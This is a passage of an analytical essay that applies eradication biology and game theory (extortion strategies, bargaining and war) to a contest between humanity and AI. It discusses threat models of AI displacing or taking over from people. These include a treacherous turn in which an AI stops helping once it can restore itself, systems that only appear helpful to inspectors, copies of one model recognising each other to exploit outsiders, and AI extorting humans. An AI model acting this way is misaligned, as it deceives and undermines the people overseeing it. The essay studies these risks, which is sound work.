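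Still, people did get better at clearing islands. The area they treated each year grew exponentially from the 1960s, yet the success rate did not fall. They developed poisoning methods in the 1970s and began to spread bait from the air in the 1990s, and teams around the world copied these techniques. The rats on one island could not warn the rats on the next. When only the incumbent plans, it can carry lessons from one contest to another, while the challenger can respond only by evolving.

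### What success requires

People need to find the challenger early, remove it faster than it reproduces, and keep it from coming back.

Early detection matters because growth compounds. An infestation that doubles ten times grows from one hectare, where eradication usually works, to about 1,000, where it probably won't. People have ten years to find it and act if it doubles every year, but just over three if it doubles every four months. In 1999 biologists found the black-striped mussel, a Caribbean species, in a 12.5-hectare bay in the harbour of Darwin, Australia, probably within six months of its arrival. The authorities quickly quarantined the bay and treated it with bleach and copper sulphate, and the mussel disappeared. If biologists had found it a few years later, it might already have spread all along the coast.

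To meet the second condition, people must remove a weed faster than it increases at every population density, including when hardly any plants are left, according to Panetta and Timmins in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions*. The same applies to animals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a herd of 1,000 goats grows by half each year, and that hunters shoot 60% of the herd while goats are easy to find. The herd then shrinks to 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 of its size each year, and after six years about 47 goats remain. If the hunters can find only a quarter of such a small herd, it grows again, by a factor of 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125. The herd will hover between about 30 and 55 while the hunting continues, and will recover when the money runs out. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* identifies the cost of removing the last animals as a problem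 in some campaigns, and lists local support among the main influences on success.

Preventing a weed from returning may matter most for eradicating it. *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* ranks this above the size of the infestation and how long the seeds survive, because the definition of eradication requires that the species is unlikely to recolonise the area.

People have met all three conditions worldwide for two viral diseases. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and international agencies declared rinderpest, a deadly cattle disease, eradicated in 2011. Smallpox was a favourable target because it infected only humans, nearly every patient developed a visible rash, and a vaccine gave lasting protection. Health workers could therefore find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it before the virus reached them. Polio is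 harder to eradicate because most infected people have no symptoms, and the campaign against it, which began in 1988, has missed several deadlines.

Smallpox also shows how slowly people can act on a good plan. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, but the WHO did not begin its decisive campaign until 1967. The last natural case came only ten years later. For most of the years between Jenner's test and the campaign, humanity had an effective vaccine against a challenger that could not plan, but smallpox kept killing people because nobody had organised vaccination everywhere at once.

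### When evolution defeats the plan

In 1955 the WHO launched a campaign to eradicate malaria. It relied heavily on spraying the insecticide DDT on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest. The planners knew that mosquitoes could evolve resistance and hoped to finish before it spread. They cleared malaria from a number of countries, but resistance spread among the mosquitoes, and malaria parasites became resistant to the main drug. The campaign also ran short of money and left out most of tropical Africa. In 1969 the WHO gave up worldwide eradication as an immediate goal.

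The planners were in a hurry because resistance can spread quickly. Suppose one mosquito in a million is resistant at the start, and spraying lets resistant mosquitoes leave twice as many young as the others. Their numbers relative to the rest double each generation, so they make up half the population after about 20 generations, or two years at ten generations a year. Heavier spraying kills more mosquitoes, but it also increases the advantage of the resistant ones, so they take over sooner.

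Planners can sometimes avoid this outcome by making the challenger solve two problems at once. Suppose one mosquito in a million resists one insecticide, and one in a million resists another. If the two kinds of resistance are unrelated, only one mosquito in a trillion resists both, and there may be none in the sprayed area. Doctors use several drugs together against tuberculosis for the same reason. This works because selection can't prepare a population for a combination it hasn't yet encountered, unless resistance to one insecticide happens to help against the other. A challenger that planned could expect the combination and prepare for both parts.

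Foresight therefore gives the incumbent an advantage over blind selection, but only if people can act before the danger arrives. The malaria planners foresaw their main problem and still failed, because mosquitoes evolved faster than governments could organise.

### Why success rates flatter planning

Conservation managers prefer to target islands where they expect to succeed. Suppose that 1,000 islands have rats, and that an eradication campaign would succeed 90% of the time on 200 of them but only 20% of the time on the other 800. If managers try 190 of the easy islands and 10 of the hard ones, they should expect 171 + 2 = 173 successes in 200 attempts, or 87%. If they had to try all 1,000, the rate would be 34%. The managers are planning well in both cases, but the higher rate reflects their ability to choose targets as well as their ability to eradicate rats.

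Humanity can't decline a contest with AI in this way and pick an easier target. AI is also already so widespread that a continent is a better comparison than a 10-hectare island.

Eradication is a demanding standard, however. Bomford and O'Brien distinguish it from control, in which people accept that the pest will stay and keep paying to limit the damage. Foxes and rabbits remain in Australia, but they have not displaced the people there. People don't need to eliminate AI to remain in charge of it either, but they do need to keep the ability to correct it, which may be possible even when eradication is not. The low eradication success rates on continents could therefore make the human position look worse than it is.

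Control lasts only while people keep it up. An island team can work hard for two years and go home, but controlling a challenger that never leaves takes sustained effort through recessions, changes of government and long periods in which nothing seems to go wrong.

### People who plan and societies that do not

Each successful island campaign needed a team that could decide what to do and pay for it. A whole society often lacks such a team, even if every member can plan. Suppose a million people can each pay $1 a month for somebody to check whether AI systems help people, and each dollar produces $3 of benefit, which everyone shares equally. If all pay, each person gains $2. But a person who stops paying saves $1 and loses only $0.000003, so everybody has a reason to stop. Economists call such a benefit a public good. Better foresight doesn't solve this problem, because the people who stop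 paying may already predict the result perfectly.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the economists Lo and Zhao (2026) build a similar problem into a model of two populations that affect each other's growth. The paper is a companion to their comparison of Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation. They ask whether selection could favour AI systems that help people, even if helping puts the systems at a disadvantage.

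The AI population in the model consists of lineages, each made up of many running copies of the same design. In each generation, which Lo and Zhao take to be three months to a year, a copy either helps people or puts all its resources into replicating itself. Helping uses a fraction c of its resources, which usually only slows the lineage's growth. But with probability p, a shock hits every copy at once, such as a flaw in the shared design or a loss of power. The copies then need someone to restore them, and people prefer those that helped, restoring a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s.

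Help therefore works like insurance. Take p = 0.05 and c = 0.10, and suppose that people never make mistakes and that AI systems can't restore themselves. A lineage that never helps will die out at the first shock. One that always helps survives, but pays the 10% cost in every normal generation. A lineage in which half the copies help does better than either, because it loses only 5% in normal generations and people restore half of it after a shock. If people give no other rewards, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

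f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

where h is the AI lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can restore. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second grows when people restore selfish copies by mistake or when the lineage can manage without people. With perfect targeting and no self-restoration, f is 50%. If people judge correctly only 90% of the time, it falls to 38%. If the lineage can also restore itself a fifth as well as people can, it falls to 14%.

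This gives two thresholds. If people's judgements fall below a certain accuracy, selection favours giving no help at all, even among AI systems that depend completely on people. Selection also favours giving no help when the systems' capacity to restore themselves exceeds a certain level, even if people judge perfectly. The table uses Lo and Zhao's formulas, with the cost of helping set at 10%.

| Chance of a shock per generation | Largest share of helpful behaviour | Accuracy people must exceed | Self-restoration at which help disappears, as a share of human capacity |
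|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 74% | 53% |
| 2% | 20% | 86% | 20% |
| 1% | 10% | 92% | 10% |

More reliable AI therefore has less reason to help people, because human help with recovery is worth less when accidents are rare. The second threshold is also likely to get closer with time. A lineage can develop ways to restore itself, and once that takes fewer resources than earning human help, the favoured share of helpful behaviour drops straight to zero. Even without such development, a growing number of copies may have to share a limited amount of human help, so each copy gains less by earning it.

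Ordinary payment is more promising than rescue. If people also reward helpful systems in normal times, and the expected extra reward makes up for the output lost by helping, selection favours systems that always help. If helping takes 10% of a copy's normal output and people tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones with 90% accuracy, a reward worth 12.5% of that output is enough. Firms and customers already pay for AI systems that are useful to them, but what is useful to them may do little for people in general.

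People can also ruin the arrangement. In another part of the model, Lo and Zhao give humans two inherited types. One makes the effort to distinguish helpful AI from selfish AI, and the other restores systems without checking. If both types share the benefits equally, checkers have fewer children and selection eliminates them. AI then has no reason to help. Checking can survive if checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves and enough people already check. Below that number, AI hardly responds, so checking isn't worth the effort and becomes rarer.

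Selection may also favour some help but not enough. Lo and Zhao calculate how much helpful behaviour people would need to survive as AI becomes abundant, and compare it with the amount that selection favours. With no rewards in normal times and no self-restoration, the favoured amount was enough in only 2.4% of 400,000 random combinations of assumptions. With a reward of 20% of normal output, the share rose to 36%. With more favourable ranges for all four of the assumptions they varied, it reached 99.7% even without rewards. Lo and Zhao warn that these figures are not probabilities, because nobody knows the right ranges. The figures are better evidence of how much the result depends on the assumptions.

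### What planning would change in the model

Neither population plans in Lo and Zhao's model. Helpful AI lineages grow faster, but they don't help people in order to earn a rescue. Humans don't decide to stop checking AI either, since each person inherits the habit and keeps it for life. The human half of the model would therefore take many generations to play out, with 25 to 120 AI generations for each human one.

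Real people can change their minds quickly, which could help or hurt. It removes the delay that protects a good habit in the model, because a person who sees neighbours benefit without paying can stop paying immediately. But people can also agree to make everyone pay and can act in advance, which blind selection can't do. A government could fund inspectors from taxes, which largely solves the problem of the million people and their dollars. It could announce which systems it will help to restore, so that developers have a reason to build helpful ones. It could also limit AI systems' ability to restore themselves before they cross the second threshold.

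A government that plans can still choose badly. Lo and Zhao consider what happens if people penalise systems they judge to be selfish by restricting how much those systems can be copied. In their example, helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, looking helpful without helping reduces it by 15%, and inspectors misjudge one system in ten. Openly selfish systems still grow fastest with a penalty of 10%, and helpful ones do with a penalty of 30%. But with a penalty of 90%, systems that only look helpful grow fastest, because the helpful ones lose too much to mistaken penalties. Helpful systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. An alarmed government might well choose a higher penalty, and inspectors would then see only systems that appear helpful.

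The benefits may also fade when control ends, so a single successful intervention is not enough. If people treat all systems alike and helpful systems leave 5% fewer successors per generation than selfish ones, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 AI generations (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077).

Planning could reverse what we should infer from an AI system's helpfulness. In the model, a system that helps people before a shock belongs to a lineage that helps. A system that planned might instead be preparing Bostrom's treacherous turn, and stop helping once it could restore itself. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more capable systems might anticipate selection pressures or influence the institutions that evaluate them, but they leave such strategies out of the model.

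Their most reassuring result is that AI cannot drive the human population to zero if AI can't restore itself at all and people's capacity to restore it shrinks with their numbers. As the human population declines, each shock does more damage to the AI population, and AI's harmful influence falls. This holds even if neither side plans. The result is a more precise version of Richards and colleagues' argument from dependence, and like theirs it fails once AI can manage without people.

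### Losing influence without an opponent

In an appendix, Lo and Zhao ask how many people would keep the ability to manage without AI. They assume that this independence puts people at a disadvantage except when AI fails. The share of independent people that selection favours is the chance of failure per human generation divided by the size of that disadvantage. If the disadvantage is 30% and AI fails in 3% of human generations, only a tenth of people stay independent. As AI becomes more reliable, fewer people could take over from it or restrain it, even if no AI system wants this result.

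Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument of this kind about modern societies. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part.
2. AI will become a more competitive substitute for people in more and more of these roles.
3. Organisations that keep people in such roles will lose to those that do not.
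4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them.
5. Losses in one area will weaken people's defences in others. For example, voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but firms that profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence the state.

Conclusion: People could permanently lose their influence over their own civilisation, even if no AI system ever plots against them.

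The third step is selection among organisations. Suppose half the firms in an industry require a person to approve every major decision, and that this makes them grow 5% more slowly each year than the others. Their share of the industry falls to 37% after ten years and to 7% after fifty. This may happen even if every manager is an excellent planner and regrets the trend. A law requiring human approval everywhere would remove the disadvantage within one country, but firms abroad could still gain by operating without such approval.

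If the AI systems don't plan against people, the argument is about a contest that the incumbent may lose even though it is the only side that plans.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects to the argument's assumption that it is bad to hand decisions to AI. It says that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that well-behaved AI could make better decisions on their behalf. This is a fair point about whether the outcome would be good, but it doesn't affect the probability of displacement, since an incumbent that gives up control willingly has still given it up. That probability depends more on whether people could take the decisions back.

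The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that such scenarios leave out most of what societies do when they change. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the loss of influence but none that would slow it. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people usually organise, protest and fight over changes that threaten them. He also points out that people react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of advanced AI might likewise produce political upheaval before the AI exists.

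This makes a smooth, unresisted decline seem unlikely. But resistance can fail, and it can also cause harm. Jedlička expects conflict, and presents his mechanisms as reasons to expect more varied futures, not safer ones. A panic about AI could lead to sensible laws, or to a race in which each government fears the others' AI more than its own.

A stronger reply is that people would begin with legal control of the firms, the machines and the state, and could use AI advice to keep it. If AI systems did what their owners wanted and gave honest advice, the owners could ask whether they were losing control and what to do about it. Voters could then change course. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* asks why people couldn't deal with such problems as they emerge. The danger of a sudden AI takeover may become obvious only when it is too late to act, but a slow decline should leave much more time.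 On this view, Kulveit and colleagues have to explain why people with excellent advisers would do nothing while they lost power over decades.

The reply is persuasive against the claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it is weaker as a reason to expect safety, because "people" do not all own the same things. The owners of AI firms might get excellent advice and become more powerful, while most other people lose their influence. Advice also does little to solve a public-good problem, because the person who saves $1 already knows what happens if everybody does the same. A firm that waits several days for people to consider the advice may also lose to one that lets the AI decide.

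Timing is the most serious difficulty. Suppose that people's power to force a change depends on how much of national income comes from human work, because workers whom nobody needs can't achieve much by striking. Suppose also that this share starts at 60%, falls by 3 points a year, and must be at least 30% for people to succeed. They then have ten years. If support for action starts at 20% and rises by 4 points a year as the harm becomes visible, a majority forms in time, after about seven and a half years. If support rises by only 2 points a year, the majority forms after 15 years, when people can no longer enforce its demands. Votes and property might keep their force longer than strikes. But the harm is easiest to stop early, when it is still too small for most people to care about.

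### How much credit to give the incumbent

For planning to prevent a displacement, people must notice the danger in time, act together, and choose something that works. If n, a and w are the chances of these three steps, each assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded, and D is the chance of displacement without any planning by the incumbent, planning lowers the chance to

D × (1 − naw)

The eradication record is mostly evidence about w, which is roughly 0.8 for islands, if returns count as failures, and about 0.3 for weeds covering 1 to 1,000 hectares. The other values in the table are guesses.

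| Challenger | Notice in time (n) | Act together (a) | Action works (w) | Displacements prevented (naw) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible and confined to a small area | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 65% |
| Visible but already widespread | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 12% |
| Spreading through ordinary economic choices, with no clear culprit | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% |

So an incumbent that plans might prevent between a tenth and two-thirds of displacements. The lower figures seem closer to the AI case, because AI is widespread and profitable, and no single team is in charge of humanity's response. Those figures could be too low if people can control AI without eradicating it, or too high if the people who gain from AI work against the response.

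The table also covers only one attempt. People who fail against rats can study what went wrong and try again. If each attempt has a 12% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three works is 32% (1 − 0.88³). Against a challenger that can't plan, later attempts should go better than the first, since only the people have learned from it. A challenger that plans would learn from the same failures and might prevent a second attempt.

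## Modelling a contest in which both sides plan

When both sides plan, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so we can't just add what planning gains for the challenger and subtract what it gains for the incumbent. A team that poisons rats doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't have to consider what the rats expect it to do next. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others do, has two useful models. In one, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and one may exploit the other. In the other, two rivals divide something that they could also fight over.

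### An unfair rule that the opponent can't escape

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). In a single round, two players who care only about their own payoffs will therefore both defect, even though each would get more if both cooperated.

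If the same players meet many times, each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. The best-known way to do this is tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's last move. Many researchers took its success as evidence that playing fairly works well in the repeated game. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) later showed that one player can force an unfair division of the gains.

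Let E be the extortioner's average payoff per round and O the opponent's. Mutual defection gives each player 1, so Press and Dyson count what each gains above 1. The extortioner enforces the rule

E − 1 = χ(O − 1)

where χ is the extortion factor, a number of at least 1 that the extortioner chooses. If χ is 3, the extortioner gains 3 for every 1 that the opponent gains. To enforce this, the extortioner needs to remember only the last round and cooperate with the probability in the final column:

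| Who cooperated in the last round | Extortioner's payoff | Opponent's payoff | (E − 1) − 3(O − 1) for that round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the opponent | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson derive the probabilities with determinants, but a shorter argument shows why they work. The extortioner's last move counts as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected. Its chance of cooperating next is that number, raised or lowered by 1/26 of the figure in the fourth column. (Dividing by any number from 13 upwards would also work.) Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall for ever. The figures in the fourth column must therefore average zero too,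 so E − 1 = 3(O − 1). This rule holds whatever the opponent does, because the argument doesn't depend on the opponent's strategy.

Suppose the opponent always cooperates. After a round of mutual cooperation, the extortioner defects with probability 4/26. After a round in which it defected, it returns to cooperation with probability 7/26. In the long run, both cooperate in 7/11 of the rounds and the extortioner exploits the opponent in the other 4/11. The opponent averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, and the extortioner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11. Less cooperation from the opponent hurts both:

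| How often the opponent cooperates | Opponent's average payoff | Extortioner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| In half the rounds, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A greedier extortioner can do slightly better, but gives the opponent less reason to cooperate. With a factor of 10, a fully cooperative opponent averages only 1.31 and the extortioner averages 4.13. The extortioner's average stays below 4.33 however large the factor is.

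Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory doesn't help the opponent of a player who looks only at the last round. Any result an opponent can achieve by remembering the last 1,000 rounds, some opponent with a one-round memory can achieve too. The opponent also can't escape the rule by changing its strategy quickly.

### Giving in and refusing

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of opponent. An "evolutionary" opponent adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score, without considering why the other player acts as it does. Against an extortioner, it can raise its score only by cooperating more, so it gives in. Press and Dyson simulated this with an extortion factor of 5, letting the opponent change its strategy in small steps that each raised its own payoff. In every run, the opponent ended up with about 1.59 and the extortioner with 3.94, though they didn't prove that this always happens.

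The other kind of opponent has a theory of mind. It understands that the extortioner has a strategy and could change it, so it may defect to make extortion unprofitable. The contest then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other rejects it.

Suppose the opponent facing a factor of 3 refuses to cooperate for 60 rounds. It scores about 55 points less than if it had given in, and the extortioner scores about 164 less. If the extortioner then switches to fair play, the opponent gets 3 per round instead of 1.91 and recovers its loss in 50 rounds. The opponent gains from refusing if the game continues for more than 50 rounds after the switch.

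But refusing is useless if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and stopped paying attention, or "gone to lunch", in Press and Dyson's phrase. An opponent that knows this does best by giving in. An extortioner may therefore gain by making itself unable to compromise, as long as the opponent finds out in time. Foresight can then be a handicap for the opponent. A player using tit for tat would answer defection with defection without considering the consequences, and the extortioner would get no more than 1.

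In a contest between humans and AI, either side could be the extortioner. Developers can currently set the terms on which AI systems operate, and a future AI system could set terms for people if it controlled something they needed. If only the challenger plans, it can insist on unfair terms and wait for the incumbent to adapt. If both plan, the result depends on which side can hold out longer and whether each believes the other might give in.

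### Winning matches and losing the population

In the blog post *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Mike Shulman (2012) called Press and Dyson's discovery astounding but disputed the conclusion, suggested by their paper's title, that extortion should spread through any evolving population. He argued that the discovery doesn't overturn the success of tit for tat. Tit for tat never beats its opponent in a single match, but it succeeds because it earns high scores with many cooperative partners, while an extortioner "wins" matches in which both players score badly.

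Shulman's evidence is a computer tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin with about 20 strategies. An extortioner with a factor of 2 won more matches than any other strategy except constant defection, but its total score was the second lowest, above only that of constant defection. Tit for tat fits neither of Press and Dyson's categories, because it has no theory of mind and doesn't adjust its strategy to raise its own score. Its matches against an extortioner end in mutual defection.

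Extortioners do badly against each other. An extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, so two that meet will eventually defect forever and get 1 each. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, conclude that extortion can't be evolutionarily stable, because other strategies do better once extortioners are common. They also tested a related strategy that holds every opponent's score at 2. It wins every match against a strategy called Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. But two Pavlov players get 3 each against each other, and in the simulations Pavlov drove its rival extinct whatever its initial share of the population.

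Whether extortion does better than cooperation depends on the size of the population. Suppose that everyone in a population of N plays everyone else, that one player always cooperates, and that the rest extort with a factor of 3. The cooperator gains 10/11 above 1 in each match. An extortioner gains 30/11 from its match with the cooperator and nothing from its other matches, so its average gain is 30/11 divided by N − 1. The two averages are equal when N is 4. In a larger population the cooperator does better and cooperation can spread, while in a smaller one the extortioners stay ahead. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, also found, for a much wider range of strategies, that extortion can persist in very small populations but generosity succeeds in large ones.

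This limits how much the evolutionary results can reassure us about AI. If thousands of separate systems had to deal with each other as well as with people, habitual extortion would hurt them. But if one AI system, or a group that acted together, faced a united humanity, there would be only two players, and extortion works best with two. Adami and Hintze note another exception, in which players that recognise their own kind cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else. They expect this advantage to be short-lived, since opponents would evolve ways around the recognition. But copies of one AI model might easily recognise each other, and people would have to work out how to interfere.

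A planner also has less reason to extort when it has several opponents. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, generated 1,000 random pairs of opponents and looked for the best reply to each pair, assuming the player knew both opponents' strategies. The best reply was often not extortionate. They also found that a longer memory sometimes helped against two opponents, although it never helps against a single extortioner.

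### What people do when someone extorts them

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested whether people give in to extortion. Sixty biology students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, for payoffs of 50, 30, 10 or 0 euro cents per round. The experimenters didn't tell the students how long the game would last or that the opponent was a program. Some programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 (strong) or 1.5 (mild). Others were generous, meaning they encouraged cooperation but would not average more than their opponents.

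| Program | Program's average per round (cents) | Student's average per round (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| Mild extortion | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| Mild generosity | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Strong generosity | 23.7 | 28.0 |

The extortionate programs beat their opponents but earned less than the generous programs. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68% against the generous ones. If they had always cooperated with the strongly extortionate program, they would have averaged about 19 cents a round and the program about 37. Their resistance therefore cost them about 6 cents a round and the program about 18.

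It is unclear how much of this was strategic refusal. The students were almost four times as likely to cooperate if the program had just cooperated, which could be a simple habit of reciprocating. More than half said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Hilbe and colleagues also considered whether 60 rounds were too few for the students to learn that cooperating earned them more. They thought this could not be the whole explanation, because cooperation rose against the generous programs, which were just as complicated.

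In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Wang, Zhou and colleagues had 256 students play 60 or 500 rounds against a strongly extortionate or strongly generous program, and told half of them that they were playing a computer. The extortionate program outscored the generous one only when the game was long and the students knew that their opponent was a computer. It then averaged 2.94 per round, compared with 2.26 for the generous program, on the usual payoff scale from 0 to 5. Students facing extortion cooperated in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100.

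So people can learn to accept unfair treatment from a machine. They may care less about fairness when no person benefits from the unfairness, or they may assume that a program won't respond to protest. The reason matters because people might resist an AI system longer if they believed it could change its terms. The stakes were also only small sums of money. People might refuse more stubbornly if their independence were at stake, or less stubbornly if they could be killed for refusing.

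Unequal power makes extortion easier. In Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one student played separate games with two others. In some groups, this central player could also swap one partner for a waiting player every ten rounds. Of the 29 central players who could do this, 13 became extortioners, compared with 1 of the 17 who could not. Those 13 earned 27.1 cents per interaction, and the other 16 earned 22.1. The extortioners' partners earned only 16.1 cents, but the few who resisted were usually replaced soon afterwards. Refusing to cooperate is a weak threat when the other side can find a replacement. People can still replace an AI system that won't cooperate, but AI would gain the advantage if it could do without human partners.

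Competition for rank can also keep extortion going. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had pairs of students play 49 rounds. In some pairs, a player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the partner. The cooperation rate was 55% without a bonus and 35% with one. Partners of the apparent extortioners often defected in protest, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. They earned less from the game itself than generous players in pairs without a bonus, and only the bonus made extortion worthwhile. Firms and governments that care mainly about staying ahead of rivals have a similar incentive.

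A fifth experiment, reported in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), found that people do try to extort, but succeed only when extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In other cases, attempts at extortion just destroyed cooperation.

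### The range of possible bargains

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, neither player can eliminate the other, so it omits the outcome that matters most in this contest. The model behind the earlier example of Strongland and Weakville allows for a decisive fight. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argues that under very broad conditions, rational states can find a settlement that both prefer to a risky and costly war.

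Suppose a challenger has a 0.7 chance of winning a prize worth 1 from an incumbent, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. By the same arithmetic as for Strongland, fighting is worth 0.6 to the challenger and 0.2 to the incumbent, so both prefer any settlement that gives the challenger between 0.6 and 0.8. In general, if p is the challenger's chance of winning, its share x has to satisfy

p − (challenger's cost) < x < p + (incumbent's cost)

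The width of this range is the sum of the two costs. If each cost were only 0.01, the range would shrink to between 0.69 and 0.71, and a small misjudgement could lead to war. This is partly why an AI system that could disable its opponents at little cost would be dangerous, even if it had no greater chance of winning.

Fearon thinks essentially two mechanisms can make rational states fight anyway. One is private information that a side has reason to misrepresent. Suppose the incumbent doesn't know whether the challenger's chance of winning is 0.5 or 0.9, and considers them equally likely. An offer of 0.8 would satisfy either kind of challenger and leave the incumbent 0.2. An offer just above 0.4 would satisfy only the weaker kind, so the incumbent would keep almost 0.6 half the time and fight a war worth 0 to it the other half. That averages almost 0.3, so the incumbent does better with the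 lower offer, even though it brings a 50% chance of war.

A strong challenger could try to prevent the war by announcing its strength, but a weak one would make the same announcement to get a better offer. The incumbent therefore needs evidence of strength that a weak challenger could not produce. Such evidence is even harder to find if the challenger prefers to conceal its strength and wait.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

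The other mechanism is the commitment problem, which arises when a side cannot convincingly promise to keep an agreement that would benefit both. Suppose both know that the challenger's chance of winning will rise from 0.7 to 0.95. Once it has risen, the challenger can expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 from fighting, so it will not accept less, and the incumbent can keep at most 0.15. The incumbent can expect 0.2 from fighting now, so it prefers to fight before the challenger's chance rises.

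Both sides would be better off with a lasting agreement that gave the challenger 0.75 and the incumbent 0.25. The challenger expects only 0.6 from an immediate war. But when the challenger becomes stronger, it can threaten war and demand at least 0.85. The incumbent can foresee this, so without a court or other power to enforce the agreement, it cannot rely on the challenger's promise, even if the promise is sincere today.

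With these assumptions, the incumbent has a reason to fight early whenever the challenger's chance of winning will rise by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here it rises by 0.25 and the costs add up to 0.2. If the challenger's chance rose only to 0.85, the incumbent could still get up to 0.25 later and would have no reason to fight now.

The challenger could try to compensate the incumbent in advance. Suppose the prize yields 1 every year, the figures above apply to each year's yield, and the change in power happens after one year. If the challenger let the incumbent keep the whole of the first year's yield, the incumbent would receive at most 1 + 0.15n over that year and the next n years. Fighting at once would give it 0.2(n + 1), which is more if n is greater than 16. Compensation in advance can therefore prevent a war over a temporary advantage, but it may fail when the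 change in power lasts for generations.

A slower rise in the challenger's power could lead to a different result. Suppose its chance of winning rises from 0.7 to 0.825 and later to 0.95. An incumbent that looks only one step ahead will settle both times, because neither rise is larger than 0.2. It ends up with at most 0.15, less than it could have expected from fighting at the beginning. An incumbent that looks further ahead will foresee this loss and may start a war. Foresight can therefore make a violent contest more likely and a gradual loss of influence less likely.

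As with Weakville, settling would protect the incumbent against extinction but not against loss of control. Fighting now would give it a 30% chance of keeping the whole prize, whereas settling later would leave it only a small share. It could lose that share too if the challenger later became certain to win a fight without any losses of its own, because the challenger could then demand everything.

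An advantage from striking first adds to the danger. According to the reading notes *Chapter 3 Bargaining (Week 3 & 4)*, Fearon thought that such an advantage narrows the range of bargains, but that preventive war against a rising rival was the more common and important problem. If attacking first raised either side's chance of winning by 0.08 in the example, the challenger would want at least 0.68 and the incumbent would concede at most 0.72. If the gain were more than 0.1, no peaceful split would satisfy both.

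### Would legal rights for AI make peace easier?

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026). They consider human-level AI systems that carry out long-term plans in the real world, and argue that such systems will by default have goals that people don't want. They conclude that under today's law, humans and these systems would probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice, whatever the other did, would be to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though the conflict would be very damaging.

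*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AI systems some of the legal rights that companies have, namely the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. According to the paper, a bare right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection that some animals have, would probably help little. Economic rights would let humans and AI systems make many small deals over a long period, so each side would have something to lose by attacking.

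Repetition does help against ordinary cheating. Suppose two sides trade every month with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and each permanently stops cooperating if the other cheats. If there is always a 90% chance of another month, honest trade brings each side 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 on average. Cheating brings 5 in the first month and 1 in each later month, an average total of only 14.

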